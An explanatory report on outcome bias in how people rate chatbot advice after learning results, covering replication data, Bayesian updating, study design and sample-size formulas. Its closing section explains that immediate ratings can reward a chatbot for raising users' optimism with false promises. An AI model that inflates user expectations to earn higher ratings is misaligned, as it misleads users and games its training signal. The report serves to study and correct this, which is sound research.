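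The losing student had therefore made the better decision. But of the 29 people who read about a winner, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about a loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey suggest several reasons for the bias. Judging decisions by their results usually works, so people may do it even where it doesn't fit. A death also draws attention to the arguments against operating, although the researchers found evidence of this in only some of their cases. Some people also treat luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

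### Do the results hold up in larger studies?

Two larger studies reused the heart operation story. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, tested 692 people online, and each person read only one version. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, included the story in a long survey of 2,058 Americans. All three studies used a scale from −3 to 3.

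| Study and decision-maker | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Toubia and colleagues, physician | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The effect is clearly not due to chance in a sample of 20 students. The replication by Aiyer and colleagues found a gap of 1.10 times the typical spread of the ratings when the physician decided, and 0.77 times when the patient did. The patient's decision is probably the cleaner test, since readers have less reason to suspect that a patient had information they lacked.

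Most people in the replication thought that outcomes should count. The average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale, whichever version people had read. So most of them weren't breaking their own rule, although the rule is hard to defend when the odds are known. Only 44 people said that outcomes shouldn't count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

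Neither the original experiment nor the replication included a version with no outcome. Readers therefore can't tell whether failure lowered the ratings, success raised them, or both.

Toubia and colleagues changed the story so that people who read about the success saw a death rate of 8%, while people who read about the failure saw a death rate of 2%. The physician whose patient died had made the safer decision but received the lower rating. If people had judged by the odds alone, they would have rated this physician higher, so 0.78 probably understates the effect of the outcome.

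About four weeks later, the same people rated the same versions again. The average rating was 1.64 after success and 1.04 after failure. The failure average had risen by 0.16 points, although nobody had told the participants anything new about the operation.

Toubia and colleagues also had a language model answer the question as each participant, using that person's replies to other parts of the survey. The simulated participants all approved of the operation and showed no significant outcome bias. A developer who uses a language model in place of human raters can't assume it will make the same mistakes they would.

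### How hindsight bias differs

People knew the odds in these experiments, but in everyday life they usually have to estimate them, and knowing the result can distort the estimate. Fischhoff tested this in 1975 with short accounts of events, including a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some readers estimated the chances of four possible endings without knowing what had happened. Others did the same after reading that one of the four had occurred, which was usually untrue.

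Readers rated an ending 10.8 percentage points more likely, on average, when they believed it had happened. Their estimates were higher in all 24 comparisons. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. People who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

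Similarly, a traveller whose ferry is cancelled may reread a chatbot's itinerary and notice a line about autumn winds that they would have skipped if the ferry had sailed.

Later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures and one success, with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations in the successful one. The evidence for outcome bias in the heart-operation story is more consistent.

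Outcome bias also doesn't seem to depend on hindsight bias. In *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?* (Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues, 2018), 121 participants judged a social worker's decision not to report the parents of a child with a broken arm. Their judgments differed depending on whether the parents turned out to be abusive, but their estimates of how likely abuse had been didn't explain the difference. A rater could therefore accept that a chatbot's advice was likely to work and still mark it down for failing.

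### When a bad outcome is real evidence

Researchers disagree about how much an outcome can show when the judge doesn't have all the information. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) examines when it is justified to judge by outcomes. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, Hershey and Baron criticised other studies for failing to establish that judging by outcomes was a bias.

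Lipshitz replied that their criticism was a probabilistic version of the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*. An example is "If it rained, the street is wet. The street is wet, so it rained." The conclusion doesn't follow, because someone might have washed the street. The same mistake about advice would be to reason that poor advice often turns out badly, so this advice, which turned out badly, was probably poor.

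That conclusion doesn't follow, but a weaker one does. If poor advice fails more often than sound advice, a failure makes it more likely than before that the advice was poor. The size of the change depends on how much more often poor advice fails:

odds of poor advice after a failure = odds before × (chance that poor advice fails / chance that sound advice fails)

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's advice is poor, and that poor advice fails 60% of the time while sound advice fails 20% of the time. Because poor advice fails three times as often, a failure raises the odds that the advice was poor from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%. The advice was still probably sound, but a user who had no other way to judge it should be more suspicious than before.

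In the roulette gamble, by contrast, the reader already knows how good the decision was. The result can't change the odds, so any fall in the rating is bias. With a chatbot, the user has to ask how much more likely this failure would have been if the answer had been bad than if it had been good.

Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether doing so is a bias. Researchers can likewise measure a fall in an answer's rating accurately without knowing how much of the fall was justified.

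### Faults, bad luck and the cases in between

A false factual claim is a fault in the answer itself, so it isn't outcome bias for a user to lower the rating after discovering the error. This holds even if the mistake was understandable, for example because the manufacturer's website was wrong. The answer is still inaccurate, though the reason for the mistake may affect how much the user trusts the chatbot's next answer.

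When a sound recommendation fails, it is bad luck. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a traveller that the 9:10 train makes a connection on 80% of days and the 9:40 on 50%. The traveller takes the 9:10 and misses the connection. The advice was still the best available. If the chatbot had said the 9:10 was certain to make the connection, it would have overstated the odds, even on days when the train made it.

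A traveller who isn't sure of the 80% figure has some reason to trust it less after a failure. Suppose the traveller is 90% sure that it is right and thinks the true figure is otherwise 50%. The chance that the figure is right is now

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.78

So a modest loss of confidence is reasonable after one missed train. If the 80% figures are right, about four out of 20 separate recommendations like this one should fail, and ten or more would fail only about 0.3% of the time. After ten failures in 20, the traveller would have good reason to distrust the figures.

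An answer can be right even though its reasoning is poor. In the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, the wrong physics reply multiplied mass by force to find the acceleration of a 2 kg block. If the block had weighed 1 kg, the same false formula would have given the right number, because multiplying by 1 is the same as dividing by 1. A researcher who checked only the final number would announce that the reply was correct, and ratings would probably rise. But anyone who used the formula for their next problem would almost certainly get it wrong. A rater who knows the physics should give the reply a low rating both before and after the announcement.

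When a properly hedged answer turns out to be wrong, its rating for accuracy should fall, but its rating for how honestly it described its confidence needn't fall much. Suppose a chatbot says it is 70% sure that a plant in a photograph is a peace lily, and the plant turns out to be something else. The identification was wrong, but about three in ten answers given with that confidence should be wrong.

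Hedging deserves this credit only if the chatbot hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Adding "I may be mistaken" to every reply doesn't help users decide which ones to check. A hedge also doesn't excuse a mistake that a quick search would have prevented. An answer that gives a dose five times too high is still bad, even if it also suggests asking a pharmacist.

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed minded confident mistakes most. They generally found it confusing but acceptable for a chatbot to express low confidence in a correct answer. In both cases the chatbot may have misstated its confidence, but a user may act on a confident mistake, while doubting a correct answer may lose them only the time it takes to check.

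Later events can make a good answer wrong. Suppose a chatbot correctly says on Monday that a museum is scheduled to open on Friday, and on Thursday the staff announce a strike. The answer was good when the chatbot gave it. The estate agent who received outdated advice about a workplace policy had a different complaint, because the policy had already ended when the agent asked about it.

A chatbot with no access to recent information couldn't have known that the rule it described had been repealed. That might matter when assigning blame, but a user should still trust the chatbot less on current rules, because the mistake shows that its information can be out of date. The mistake is much weaker evidence about its help with algebra.

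The wording of the rating question therefore matters. Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of the thinking behind a decision because responsibility and punishment can reasonably depend on the harm done. Satisfaction can also reasonably depend on the outcome. A shopper whose television burns out can truthfully report being dissatisfied with the purchase, but a company that treats that score as a rating of the chatbot's advice is misreading it.

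### How much should one mistake count?

Even an unbiased person will often lower their trust more after a mistake than they raise it after a correct answer. Suppose someone tries a new chatbot and thinks it equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 50% of the time. Before seeing any answers, they should expect it to be right

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

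of the time. They then ask a question and learn that the answer was correct. A good chatbot is more likely to have given a correct answer, so the chance that this is a good one rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / 0.70 ≈ 0.643

If the answer was wrong instead, that chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / 0.30 ≈ 0.167

They can use the new chance to work out again how often they should expect the chatbot to be right.

| What the person has learned | Chance that the chatbot is a good one | Expected reliability |
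|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| The answer was correct | 0.643 | 0.757 |
| The answer was wrong | 0.167 | 0.567 |

Expected reliability rises by 0.057 after a correct answer and falls by 0.133 after a wrong one, more than twice as much. The fall is larger because the poor chatbot makes mistakes five times as often as the good one, so a single mistake is strong evidence that the chatbot is the poor one. A correct answer is much weaker evidence that it is the good one, since even the poor chatbot is right half of the time.

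### Why unbiased shifts should average zero

The rise and the fall in this example are linked. The person expected a correct answer with a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one with a probability of 0.3. If each shift is multiplied by its probability, the two cancel out, apart from rounding:

0.7 × 0.057 − 0.3 × 0.133 ≈ 0

This has to be true of anyone who updates without bias. Suppose a person could predict that learning the truth would lower their rating on average. They would already have a reason to lower it, before learning anything. A sensible first rating must therefore equal the average of the two possible second ratings, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. If q is the person's own estimate of the chance that the answer is right, then

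R₁ = q × (R₂ if right) + (1 − q) × (R₂ if wrong)

Subtracting R₁ from both sides gives a test for bias:

q × (shift if right) + (1 − q) × (shift if wrong) = 0

In the screenshot experiment, the rise of 0.454 points in trust and the fall of 1.419 pass the test if q is about 0.76. Average trust also stays level when about 76% of answers are correct, but q is the rater's own estimate of how likely the reply is to be right. People who had thought the reply about 76% likely to be right could have reacted this way without bias, so a fall three times as large as the rise isn't evidence of unfairness by itself.

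The shifts in overall impression require a q of about 81%. A person should have only one estimate of how likely a given reply is to be right, so the two figures should match. They are fairly close, given that people may use the two rating scales differently.

The weakness of this argument is that nobody asked participants how likely they thought the reply was to be right. If they had thought it only 60% likely, an unbiased reaction would have balanced the rise of 0.454 points with a fall of 0.68, less than half the actual fall. If they had thought it 90% likely, the balancing fall would have been 4.1 points, more than the scale allows. The data could therefore show an overreaction to mistakes, a fair reaction or one that was too mild.

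### The average shift depends on the mix of answers

The test uses the rater's own estimate, not the actual share of correct answers. Participants in the screenshot experiment didn't know that about half of the replies were wrong. Average trust fell for all three topics, by 0.44 to 0.56 points.

If the researchers had made 90% of the replies correct, and people had reacted to each reveal in the same way, average trust would have risen by 0.27 points. The headline would then have been that people gain trust in chatbots once they learn the truth, rather than lose it.

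If raters are unbiased, a fall in their average rating means that they expected more correct answers than they got. In an experiment, the researchers decide how many answers are correct. A fall in everyday use would therefore be better evidence that people trust a chatbot too much, provided that they are as likely to learn of its correct answers as of its mistakes.

### Why this is only a rough check

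The zero-average rule applies to expectations, such as the chance that a chatbot's next answer will be right. A trust rating from 1 to 5 is a cruder measure. Suppose people divide reliability into five equal bands, so that a rating of 3 means 40% to 60% and 4 means 60% to 80%. The person with the new chatbot expects it to be right 70% of the time, so they would start at 4. A correct answer would raise their expectation to 75.7%, which is still a 4. A wrong one would lower it to 56.7%, which is a 3.

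Their beliefs changed exactly as they should, but their ratings fail the test:

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3

The top of the scale causes a similar problem, because a rater who starts at 5 can't give a higher rating later, even if they had some doubts. Both problems could make fair raters look biased against chatbots that make mistakes.

The test can also miss real bias. Consider the heart operation, which 92% of patients survive. A judge who knows the odds shouldn't change their rating of the decision at all. Suppose they instead raise it by 0.10 points when the patient lives and lower it by 1.15 when the patient dies. The weighted average is zero:

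0.92 × 0.10 − 0.08 × 1.15 = 0

This judge passes the test, even though both shifts are pure outcome bias. The test detects unbalanced reactions but not reactions that are too strong in both directions. Researchers need other designs to find those, such as comparing ratings of the same advice after different outcomes.

The size of the shifts does offer a clue. A simple way to estimate reliability is to keep a tally of right and wrong answers. Someone who has seen n answers divides the number of right ones by n. After one more answer, their estimate will be higher by 1 / (n + 1) if that answer was right than if it was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, which is four points wide, the difference is

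4 / (n + 1)

In the screenshot experiment, the rise and the fall in trust add up to 1.873 points. That corresponds to an n of about 1.1, as if people had seen only about one answer before. For someone who had seen 20 answers, the rise and fall would add up to only 0.19 points.

All participants used generative AI at least once a month, so most had probably seen far more than one answer. If they applied that experience to the chatbot in the screenshot, they reacted much too strongly. But they had never used this chatbot, so they may have reasonably treated it as almost unknown. The calculation also assumes that each point of trust represents an equal step in reliability, which nobody has tested.

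## How can a study separate justified updating from outcome bias?

A study can separate justified updating from outcome bias by telling raters how likely the advice was to work and varying only whether it did. If raters who know the odds still rate the advice higher after a success than after a failure, the difference is outcome bias.

Ratings can also change for reasons other than learning or bias. They may drift, or people may try to please the researcher. Some people stick to what they said before, and some never give a second rating. Researchers have to deal with these problems before they can separate learning from bias.

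### Ratings that drift by themselves

People often give a different rating the second time even when nothing has changed. Someone may have been in a good mood the first time, or clicked 5 when they could as easily have clicked 4. Unusually high ratings therefore tend to be lower the next time, and unusually low ones higher, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. If r is the correlation between people's first and second ratings, and the average and spread of the ratings stay the same, then

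expected R₂ = average + r × (R₁ − average)

Suppose the average rating is 3.7 and r is 0.6. People who first gave a 5 will give an average second rating of 3.7 + 0.6 × 1.3, or about 4.5. Their ratings fall by about half a point even though they have learned nothing new. A company that asked only its most satisfied users to rate again could mistake this fall for disappointment.

A no-reveal control group removes the problem, as long as researchers select its members the same way they select the reveal group. If the reveal group includes only people who first gave a 5, the control group must also include only people who first gave a 5.

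Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used a similar control to study whether people learn which AI to rely on. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI, which argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation tested whether this record affected how easily the AI could persuade people.

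When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the always-helpful AI 67% of the time and the never-helpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference. If the researchers had tested only people who received feedback, they might have concluded that people can recognise a bad adviser by talking to it.

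### Ratings shaped by earlier ratings

Giving a first rating can itself affect the second. There is evidence that it can exaggerate a later reaction, and better evidence that it can dampen one.

In *The cost of asking*, White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020) looked for exaggeration in four surveys of 868 managers and other professionals. Each person rated their business unit's strategy twice on a seven-point scale, with 88 other questions in between. They gave one of these ratings just after rating the general state of their organisation, and the other when they had only been asked to think about it.

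In the first survey, people who rated their organisation above its strategy gave the strategy 4.46 after rating the organisation and 5.15 after only thinking about the organisation. People who rated the organisation below the strategy gave the strategy 5.91 after rating the organisation and 5.35 after only thinking about it. Rating one thing seemed to increase its contrast with the next thing rated.

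But regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. The researchers sorted people by comparing their organisation rating with the strategy rating that came straight after it. Someone who happened to rate the strategy low that time was more likely to count as preferring the organisation, and would probably rate the strategy higher the other time anyway. White and colleagues checked whether random noise could hide a real effect, but they didn't test whether it could produce this pattern on its own.

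Their earlier laboratory experiments are more convincing because the researchers decided in advance which advertisements or faces were positive and which were negative. People judged a negative one more harshly after a positive one if they had rated the positive one than if they had only seen it.

The evidence for dampening comes from studies that asked the same question before and after giving people new information. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, concluded from six experiments that asking beforehand didn't distort the results. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, found a small distortion in six experiments with 13,163 American adults.

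One of these experiments resembles a correctness reveal. Some participants read that foreign aid makes up only about 1% of the federal budget, which increased their support for aid. In one sample, reading this fact raised support by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people who gave their opinion only afterwards, and by 0.068 among people who had also given it beforehand.

Across all experiments and samples, asking beforehand shrank the effects by 20% on average, with a plausible range of about 12% to 29%. It also roughly halved the statistical uncertainty, so Jordan and colleagues still recommend it for most studies.

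The effects may have shrunk because some people wanted to seem consistent. In the three experiments where researchers could check, about 70% of answers were the same both times. When more questions separated the two ratings, the effects if anything shrank slightly more.

Researchers can't avoid the problem by asking people whether they changed their minds, because half of the people whose answers changed reported that their views had stayed about the same.

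A better solution is to add a group that rates only after the reveal. Suppose this group gives failed advice an average rating of 2.4, while people who also rated it beforehand give it 2.7 after the reveal. Rating it beforehand then raised the later rating by 0.3 points. If the group that rated only once gives the higher average instead, rating beforehand made people harsher.

Judging individual answers can affect later ratings. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), some participants marked whether a system had correctly found the faces in a set of images. Everyone rated the system's accuracy after each of three rounds. Its accuracy never changed, but giving this feedback affected how accurate and trustworthy people thought it was. Researchers who compare groups should therefore have each group judge the same number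 of answers.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

When people rate an answer, learn that it was wrong and are then asked to rate it again, they can easily guess what the researcher expects. This is even easier if the question restates the verdict, as it did in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. A more neutral prompt would repeat the original question word for word and add only that people may keep or change their rating.

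In other fields, such hints don't seem to matter much. After reviewing the evidence from economics in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) concluded that good design is normally enough to deal with them. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, which covers political studies with over 12,000 participants, telling people an experiment's purpose didn't change its results. But the purpose of a re-rating study is unusually obvious, so these findings may not apply.

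Participants may lower their ratings because they guess that the researchers expect it. To measure this effect, *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposes deliberately encouraging participants to respond in a particular way. In a re-rating study, one group could read that the researchers expect lower ratings after the reveal, and another that they expect higher ones. If the groups' average ratings of failed advice are 2.0 and 2.3, the average without a hint probably lies in between, and guessing can't explain a fall of a whole point.

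False feedback can also help if people can check the answer. Suppose a chatbot adds up a restaurant bill correctly, and the researcher announces that the total is wrong. Anyone who redoes the sum, finds no mistake and still lowers their rating is probably going along with the researcher. If people can't check the answer, they may lower their rating because they believe the announcement.

False feedback is a form of deception, as Kelly warned, so researchers could model their consent form on the one Jones and colleagues used, which told participants that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. It would be safer to avoid false feedback about subjects such as drug doses, because a participant might leave before hearing the correction.

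### People who never rate again

As in the everyday study with the BITE browser extension, the answers people never re-rate may differ from the ones they do. People might drop out because they were disappointed, or because they were satisfied and had nothing to add.

Researchers should report how many people dropped out of each group and what first ratings they gave. They can also calculate how much the missing ratings could matter. Suppose 70 out of 100 people rate again, and their ratings fall by 0.5 points on average. If the other 30 would have kept their ratings, the true average shift is

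0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.35

It is −0.95 if those 30 would have lowered their ratings by 2 points each, and −0.05 if they would have raised them by 1 point each.

Dropouts also reduce the benefit of asking twice. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the expected gain in precision rests on the assumption that the extra questions don't cause any participants to drop out.

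### Crossing the advice with the outcome

Once researchers have dealt with these problems, they can measure outcome bias by varying the quality of the advice and its outcome independently. Suppose a chatbot advises a traveller which of two trains to take at the same price. The first makes the connection on 80% of days and the second on 30%. The chatbot recommends the first train in the sound version and the second in the poor version. Raters see both percentages. They then learn that the traveller made the connection, learn that the traveller missed it, or learn nothing about the outcome.

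These are invented ratings from people who learned the outcome:

| Advice | Connection made | Connection missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Poor | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

For advice of the same quality, a good outcome raises the rating by 1.0 or 1.2 points, an average of 1.1. The raters knew the odds, so this increase is outcome bias. They also recognised sound advice, rating it 1.3 points higher on average than poor advice with the same outcome.

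Now suppose a company collects the same ratings without recording which advice was sound. It has 100 ratings of sound advice and 100 of poor advice, and the trains perform as expected. The sound advice leads to 80 good outcomes and 20 bad ones, and the poor advice to 30 good ones and 70 bad ones. The average ratings are

after a good outcome: (80 × 4.4 + 30 × 3.2) / 110 ≈ 4.07

after a bad outcome: (20 × 3.4 + 70 × 2.0) / 90 ≈ 2.31

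The difference is 1.76 points, but the effect of the outcome at fixed quality is only 1.1. The other 0.66 points arise because sound advice came before 73% of the good outcomes but only 22% of the bad ones, so the company is also partly comparing sound advice with poor advice.

Most of the 1.76-point difference was bias, but the rest was a fair reaction to bad advice. The company would overstate the bias by 60% if it treated the whole difference as bias.

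The same figures show how strongly people should react when they can't see the quality of the advice. Suppose they know only that half of the chatbot's recommendations are sound, that sound ones work 80% of the time and that poor ones work 30% of the time. After a good outcome, they should be 73% sure that the advice was sound, and after a bad one, 22% sure. If they value sound advice 1.3 points more than poor advice, their ratings should differ by

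(0.727 − 0.222) × 1.3 ≈ 0.66

So a difference of 0.66 points would be justified updating for these raters, and any larger difference would be an overreaction. For raters who can see the odds for each train, no difference is justified.

This only works if people understand the odds and believe them. Aiyer and colleagues let participants continue only after they had correctly answered four questions about the heart operation, including one about its death rate.

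Even when people know how accurate an AI is, they may not use that knowledge. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), researchers told some participants how accurate an AI's recommendations were. One type of recommendation was correct 73.3% of the time. Participants given this information later estimated 70.9% on average, while those without it estimated 65.1%. But both groups changed their beliefs in much the same way when they received a recommendation.

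Researchers should therefore ask raters for the odds again after revealing the outcome. If a rater still puts the train's chances at 80% but now rates the advice lower, the lower rating reflects outcome bias. If the rater's estimate has dropped to 60%, they may not have believed the original figure.

The design works best for advice that involves chance, so it wouldn't suit the question of whether a television has 8K. But researchers could adapt the online shop that Liang and colleagues built by adding breakdown rates to the product details and telling buyers whether their television had broken down, instead of whether it had the right features.

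### What the no-outcome condition adds

The no-outcome condition shows how much of the bias comes from success and how much from failure. Suppose people who weren't told whether the traveller made the connection rated the sound advice 4.2 and the poor advice 2.8. Success would then have raised ratings by 0.3 points on average and failure would have lowered them by 0.8, so most of the bias would be a penalty for bad luck.

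*Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* (Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues, 2019) included a condition like this in a study of 46 parents with young children. They read about other parents who had gone against professional advice, for example by refusing a vaccination a doctor had recommended. Each story had one version that ended well, one that ended badly and one that gave no outcome. Participants rated the decision from 1 (worst possible) to 7 (best possible).

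On average, they rated the decisions 4.19 after a good outcome, 3.44 with no outcome and 2.58 after a bad one. Good and bad outcomes therefore seemed to matter about equally overall, but the pattern varied from story to story. The no-outcome ratings below are calculated from the averages and differences in the paper.

| What the parents decided about | No outcome | Change after a good outcome | Change after a bad outcome |
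|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine for car sickness | 4.39 | +0.44 | −1.39 |
| Starting school | 4.37 | +0.63 | −1.15 |
| Recreational sport | 3.61 | +1.59 | −0.76 |
| Vaccination | 1.37 | +0.39 | −0.11 |

For car sickness and school, only the fall after a bad outcome was statistically significant. For sport, a good outcome had the larger effect.

Participants already rated the decision not to vaccinate so low that a bad outcome could hardly lower the rating further. Without the no-outcome version, researchers might have taken the small gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes as evidence of fair judgment. Damnjanović and colleagues conclude that parents show less outcome bias when a decision matters more to them, but this conclusion depends heavily on the vaccination story.

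The stories also didn't give any odds. Someone who reads that a child was sick several times on a car journey might reasonably infer that this child was prone to car sickness, and that the parents should have known. So the changes in the table could include justified updating as well as bias.

A no-outcome rating is a useful baseline, but it may be wrong. Raters who ignored the train percentages might give both recommendations 3.5 whatever happened to the traveller. They would show no outcome bias but would be poor judges of advice. A study needs to include both sound and poor advice to detect this.

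### Why ask three separate questions?

A satisfaction rating combines several judgements, so researchers should ask people separately how good the answer was given what could be known at the time, how useful it turned out to be, and whether they would rely on the source again.

The table shows which shifts count as bias, after subtracting any change in the no-reveal control.

| Question | If raters know the odds | If raters don't know the odds |
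|---|---|---|
| How good was the answer, given what could be known? | Any shift is bias | Only a shift larger than the outcome justifies is bias |
| How useful did it prove? | A shift is expected | A shift is expected |
| Would you rely on the source again? | Any shift is bias | Only a shift larger than the outcome justifies is bias |

Ratings of usefulness should depend on the outcome, since advice that made a traveller miss a connection wasn't much use to them. Before the outcome, raters can only predict how useful the advice will be, so a change in their rating shows how far off their prediction was. The change would be bias only if they were reacting to something the advice hadn't affected, such as the traveller losing a suitcase.

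When raters know the odds, every shift in reliance counts as bias, even if they know little about the chatbot's past performance. They could already see that it had recommended the better train, and a missed connection doesn't make the chatbot any less likely to choose the better train next time. A shift could be justified if the raters doubted the percentages, which is another reason to ask about the odds again.

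Researchers can also test reliance through behaviour. After the second rating, they could offer the rater a new recommendation from the same chatbot and record whether the rater follows it, much as Jones and colleagues did in the fifth conversation of their study.

The order of the questions also affects the answers. White and colleagues describe a poll in which 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked right after the same question about Al Gore. Researchers should vary the order of the three questions between people but keep it the same for both of a person's ratings.

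Asking people to explain their ratings cannot replace asking separate questions. In the experiment by Aiyer and colleagues, the outcome changed the average rating by more than a point, but only 16.5% of participants mentioned the outcome in their explanations.

### A protocol that researchers could run

The study needs about 20 pieces of advice, each in a sound and a poor version and each with known odds. Researchers assign participants at random to one of three groups:

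- **Outcome group:** rates the advice, learns whether it worked and rates it again.
- **No-reveal control:** rates the advice twice without learning the outcome.
- **After-only group:** learns the outcome before giving its only rating.

Each person judges four different pieces of advice and never sees the same one with two outcomes. Researchers should show equal numbers of successes and failures to compare the outcomes fairly. They should also tell participants that this balance is deliberate, so that nobody takes it as evidence about the true odds.

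The questions use a scale from 1 to 5:

1. "Given what could be known at the time, how good was this advice?"
2. "How useful do you expect this advice to prove?" After the outcome, this becomes "How useful did this advice prove?"
3. "How likely would you be to rely on this chatbot's next recommendation?"

Before seeing the data, the researchers should commit to a main test, such as the effect of the outcome on answers to the first question.

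**Analysing the shifts.** Ratings from the same person aren't independent, and neither are ratings of the same piece of advice. A suitable model for each shift is

Δ = b₀ + b₁ × success + b₂ × failure + person + item + error

"Success" is 1 if the rater learned that the advice worked, "failure" is 1 if the rater learned that it failed, and each is 0 otherwise. Both are 0 in the no-reveal control, so b₀ is the average drift. The effect of learning about a success is b₁, the effect of learning about a failure is b₂, and outcome bias is b₁ − b₂. Researchers can fit the model separately for sound and poor advice. They should also let the effect of the outcome vary across pieces of advice.

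The person term allows for differences in how much people change their ratings. Some hardly change them at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) studied how people revise their beliefs about an AI. People who hadn't updated in either of two other tasks failed to update in a given task 81.8% of the time, compared with 10.7% for people who had updated in both. An unchanged rating may therefore reflect a person's general habit rather than a careful judgement that the outcome was irrelevant.

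If researchers also measure mood at both ratings, they can adjust for it with a regression that uses the change in mood to help predict the change in rating (Brauer, 2018). But a bad outcome may itself put people in a bad mood, and adjusting for mood would then hide part of the bias.

**Checking for carryover.** A failure in one case might make people harsher about the next. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, studied this problem in experiments where each person experiences two conditions, half of them in one order and half in the other. They showed that

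combined estimate = true effect + (carryover gap / 2)

The carryover gap is the earlier condition's effect on the later rating when failure comes first, minus that effect when success comes first. Suppose the true effect of the outcome is 1.1 points, but people keep their later ratings a little too close to their earlier ones. Those who judged a failure first rate the later success 0.2 points too low, and those who judged a success first rate the later failure 0.2 points too high. The gap is −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4, and the estimate combining both orders is 0.9 points instead of 1.1.

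Researchers often test for carryover and combine the ratings if they don't find any. Liu and Zhang advise against this, because the test can easily miss real carryover. When they added an artificial carryover of 0.20 points to data from an earlier experiment, the test didn't detect it. They recommend explaining why the gap should be small and reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the result. An estimate of 0.9 points, for example, would be entirely due to carryover only if the gap were 1.8 points.

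Researchers should also report results from the first piece of advice each person judged, because no earlier case could have affected those ratings.

**Choosing the number of participants.** It is safest to plan for these first judgements alone and treat the other three as a bonus. For the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of D points, the number of people needed for each outcome is

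n = 2.8² × (SD₁² + SD₂²) / D²

SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the shifts after success and failure. The experiment by Warren and colleagues gives a rough guide, with standard deviations of 0.77 points when people learned that a reply was right and 1.23 when they learned that it was wrong. To detect a bias of 0.3 points, researchers would need

2.8² × (0.77² + 1.23²) / 0.3² ≈ 184

people for each outcome. This assumes that the outcome has the same effect for every piece of advice. If the effect varies between pieces of advice with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the required number becomes

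n = (SD₁² + SD₂²) / (D² / 2.8² − 0.2² / number of pieces of advice)

With 20 pieces of advice, this gives about 223 people per outcome, and with four, more than 1,400. With three, the denominator is negative, so no number of participants would be enough to draw a reliable conclusion about advice in general. Writing more pieces of advice can therefore be much cheaper than recruiting more people.

The outcome group would need 446 people, half for each outcome, and the no-reveal control group would need about 223. An after-only group of 446 would bring the total to 1,115. If people gave their second ratings a week later and 29% dropped out, as they did between the two sessions of the parents' study, researchers would have to recruit about 1,570.

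An after-only group of this size could detect only a large distortion from the first rating. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the first rating would have to change the measured effect of the outcome by at least about 0.4 points to be detectable. Detecting a 20% reduction, like the average that Jordan and colleagues found, in an effect of 1.1 points would take more than 3,100 people across the outcome and after-only groups.

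## Should AI systems be trained or ranked on the later rating?

The later rating is a better training or ranking target than the first when raters learn facts that the AI hid or got wrong, but a worse one when they mostly learn how lucky the user was. Developers can instead ask raters how good an answer was given what could be known at the time, or measure what happened without using ratings.

### Why an early rating can reward false promises

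Liang and colleagues use two formulas to explain the problem. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K", and let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is how well things turn out for that user in that world. It depends on z because what users believe affects what they buy.

A user who rates the conversation straight away can only go by what they expect, which gives the *foresight value*:

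foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

Here b(s | z) is how likely the user thinks each state is, and Σ means adding up over all the states. The chatbot's words can change b, so making the user more optimistic earns a higher rating. The *hindsight value* keeps the same U but takes the probabilities from somewhere else:

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × U(s, z)

P(s | w) comes from a simulator whose information, w, excludes the conversation. The chatbot can still influence what the user does, but not the probability that the television has 8K.

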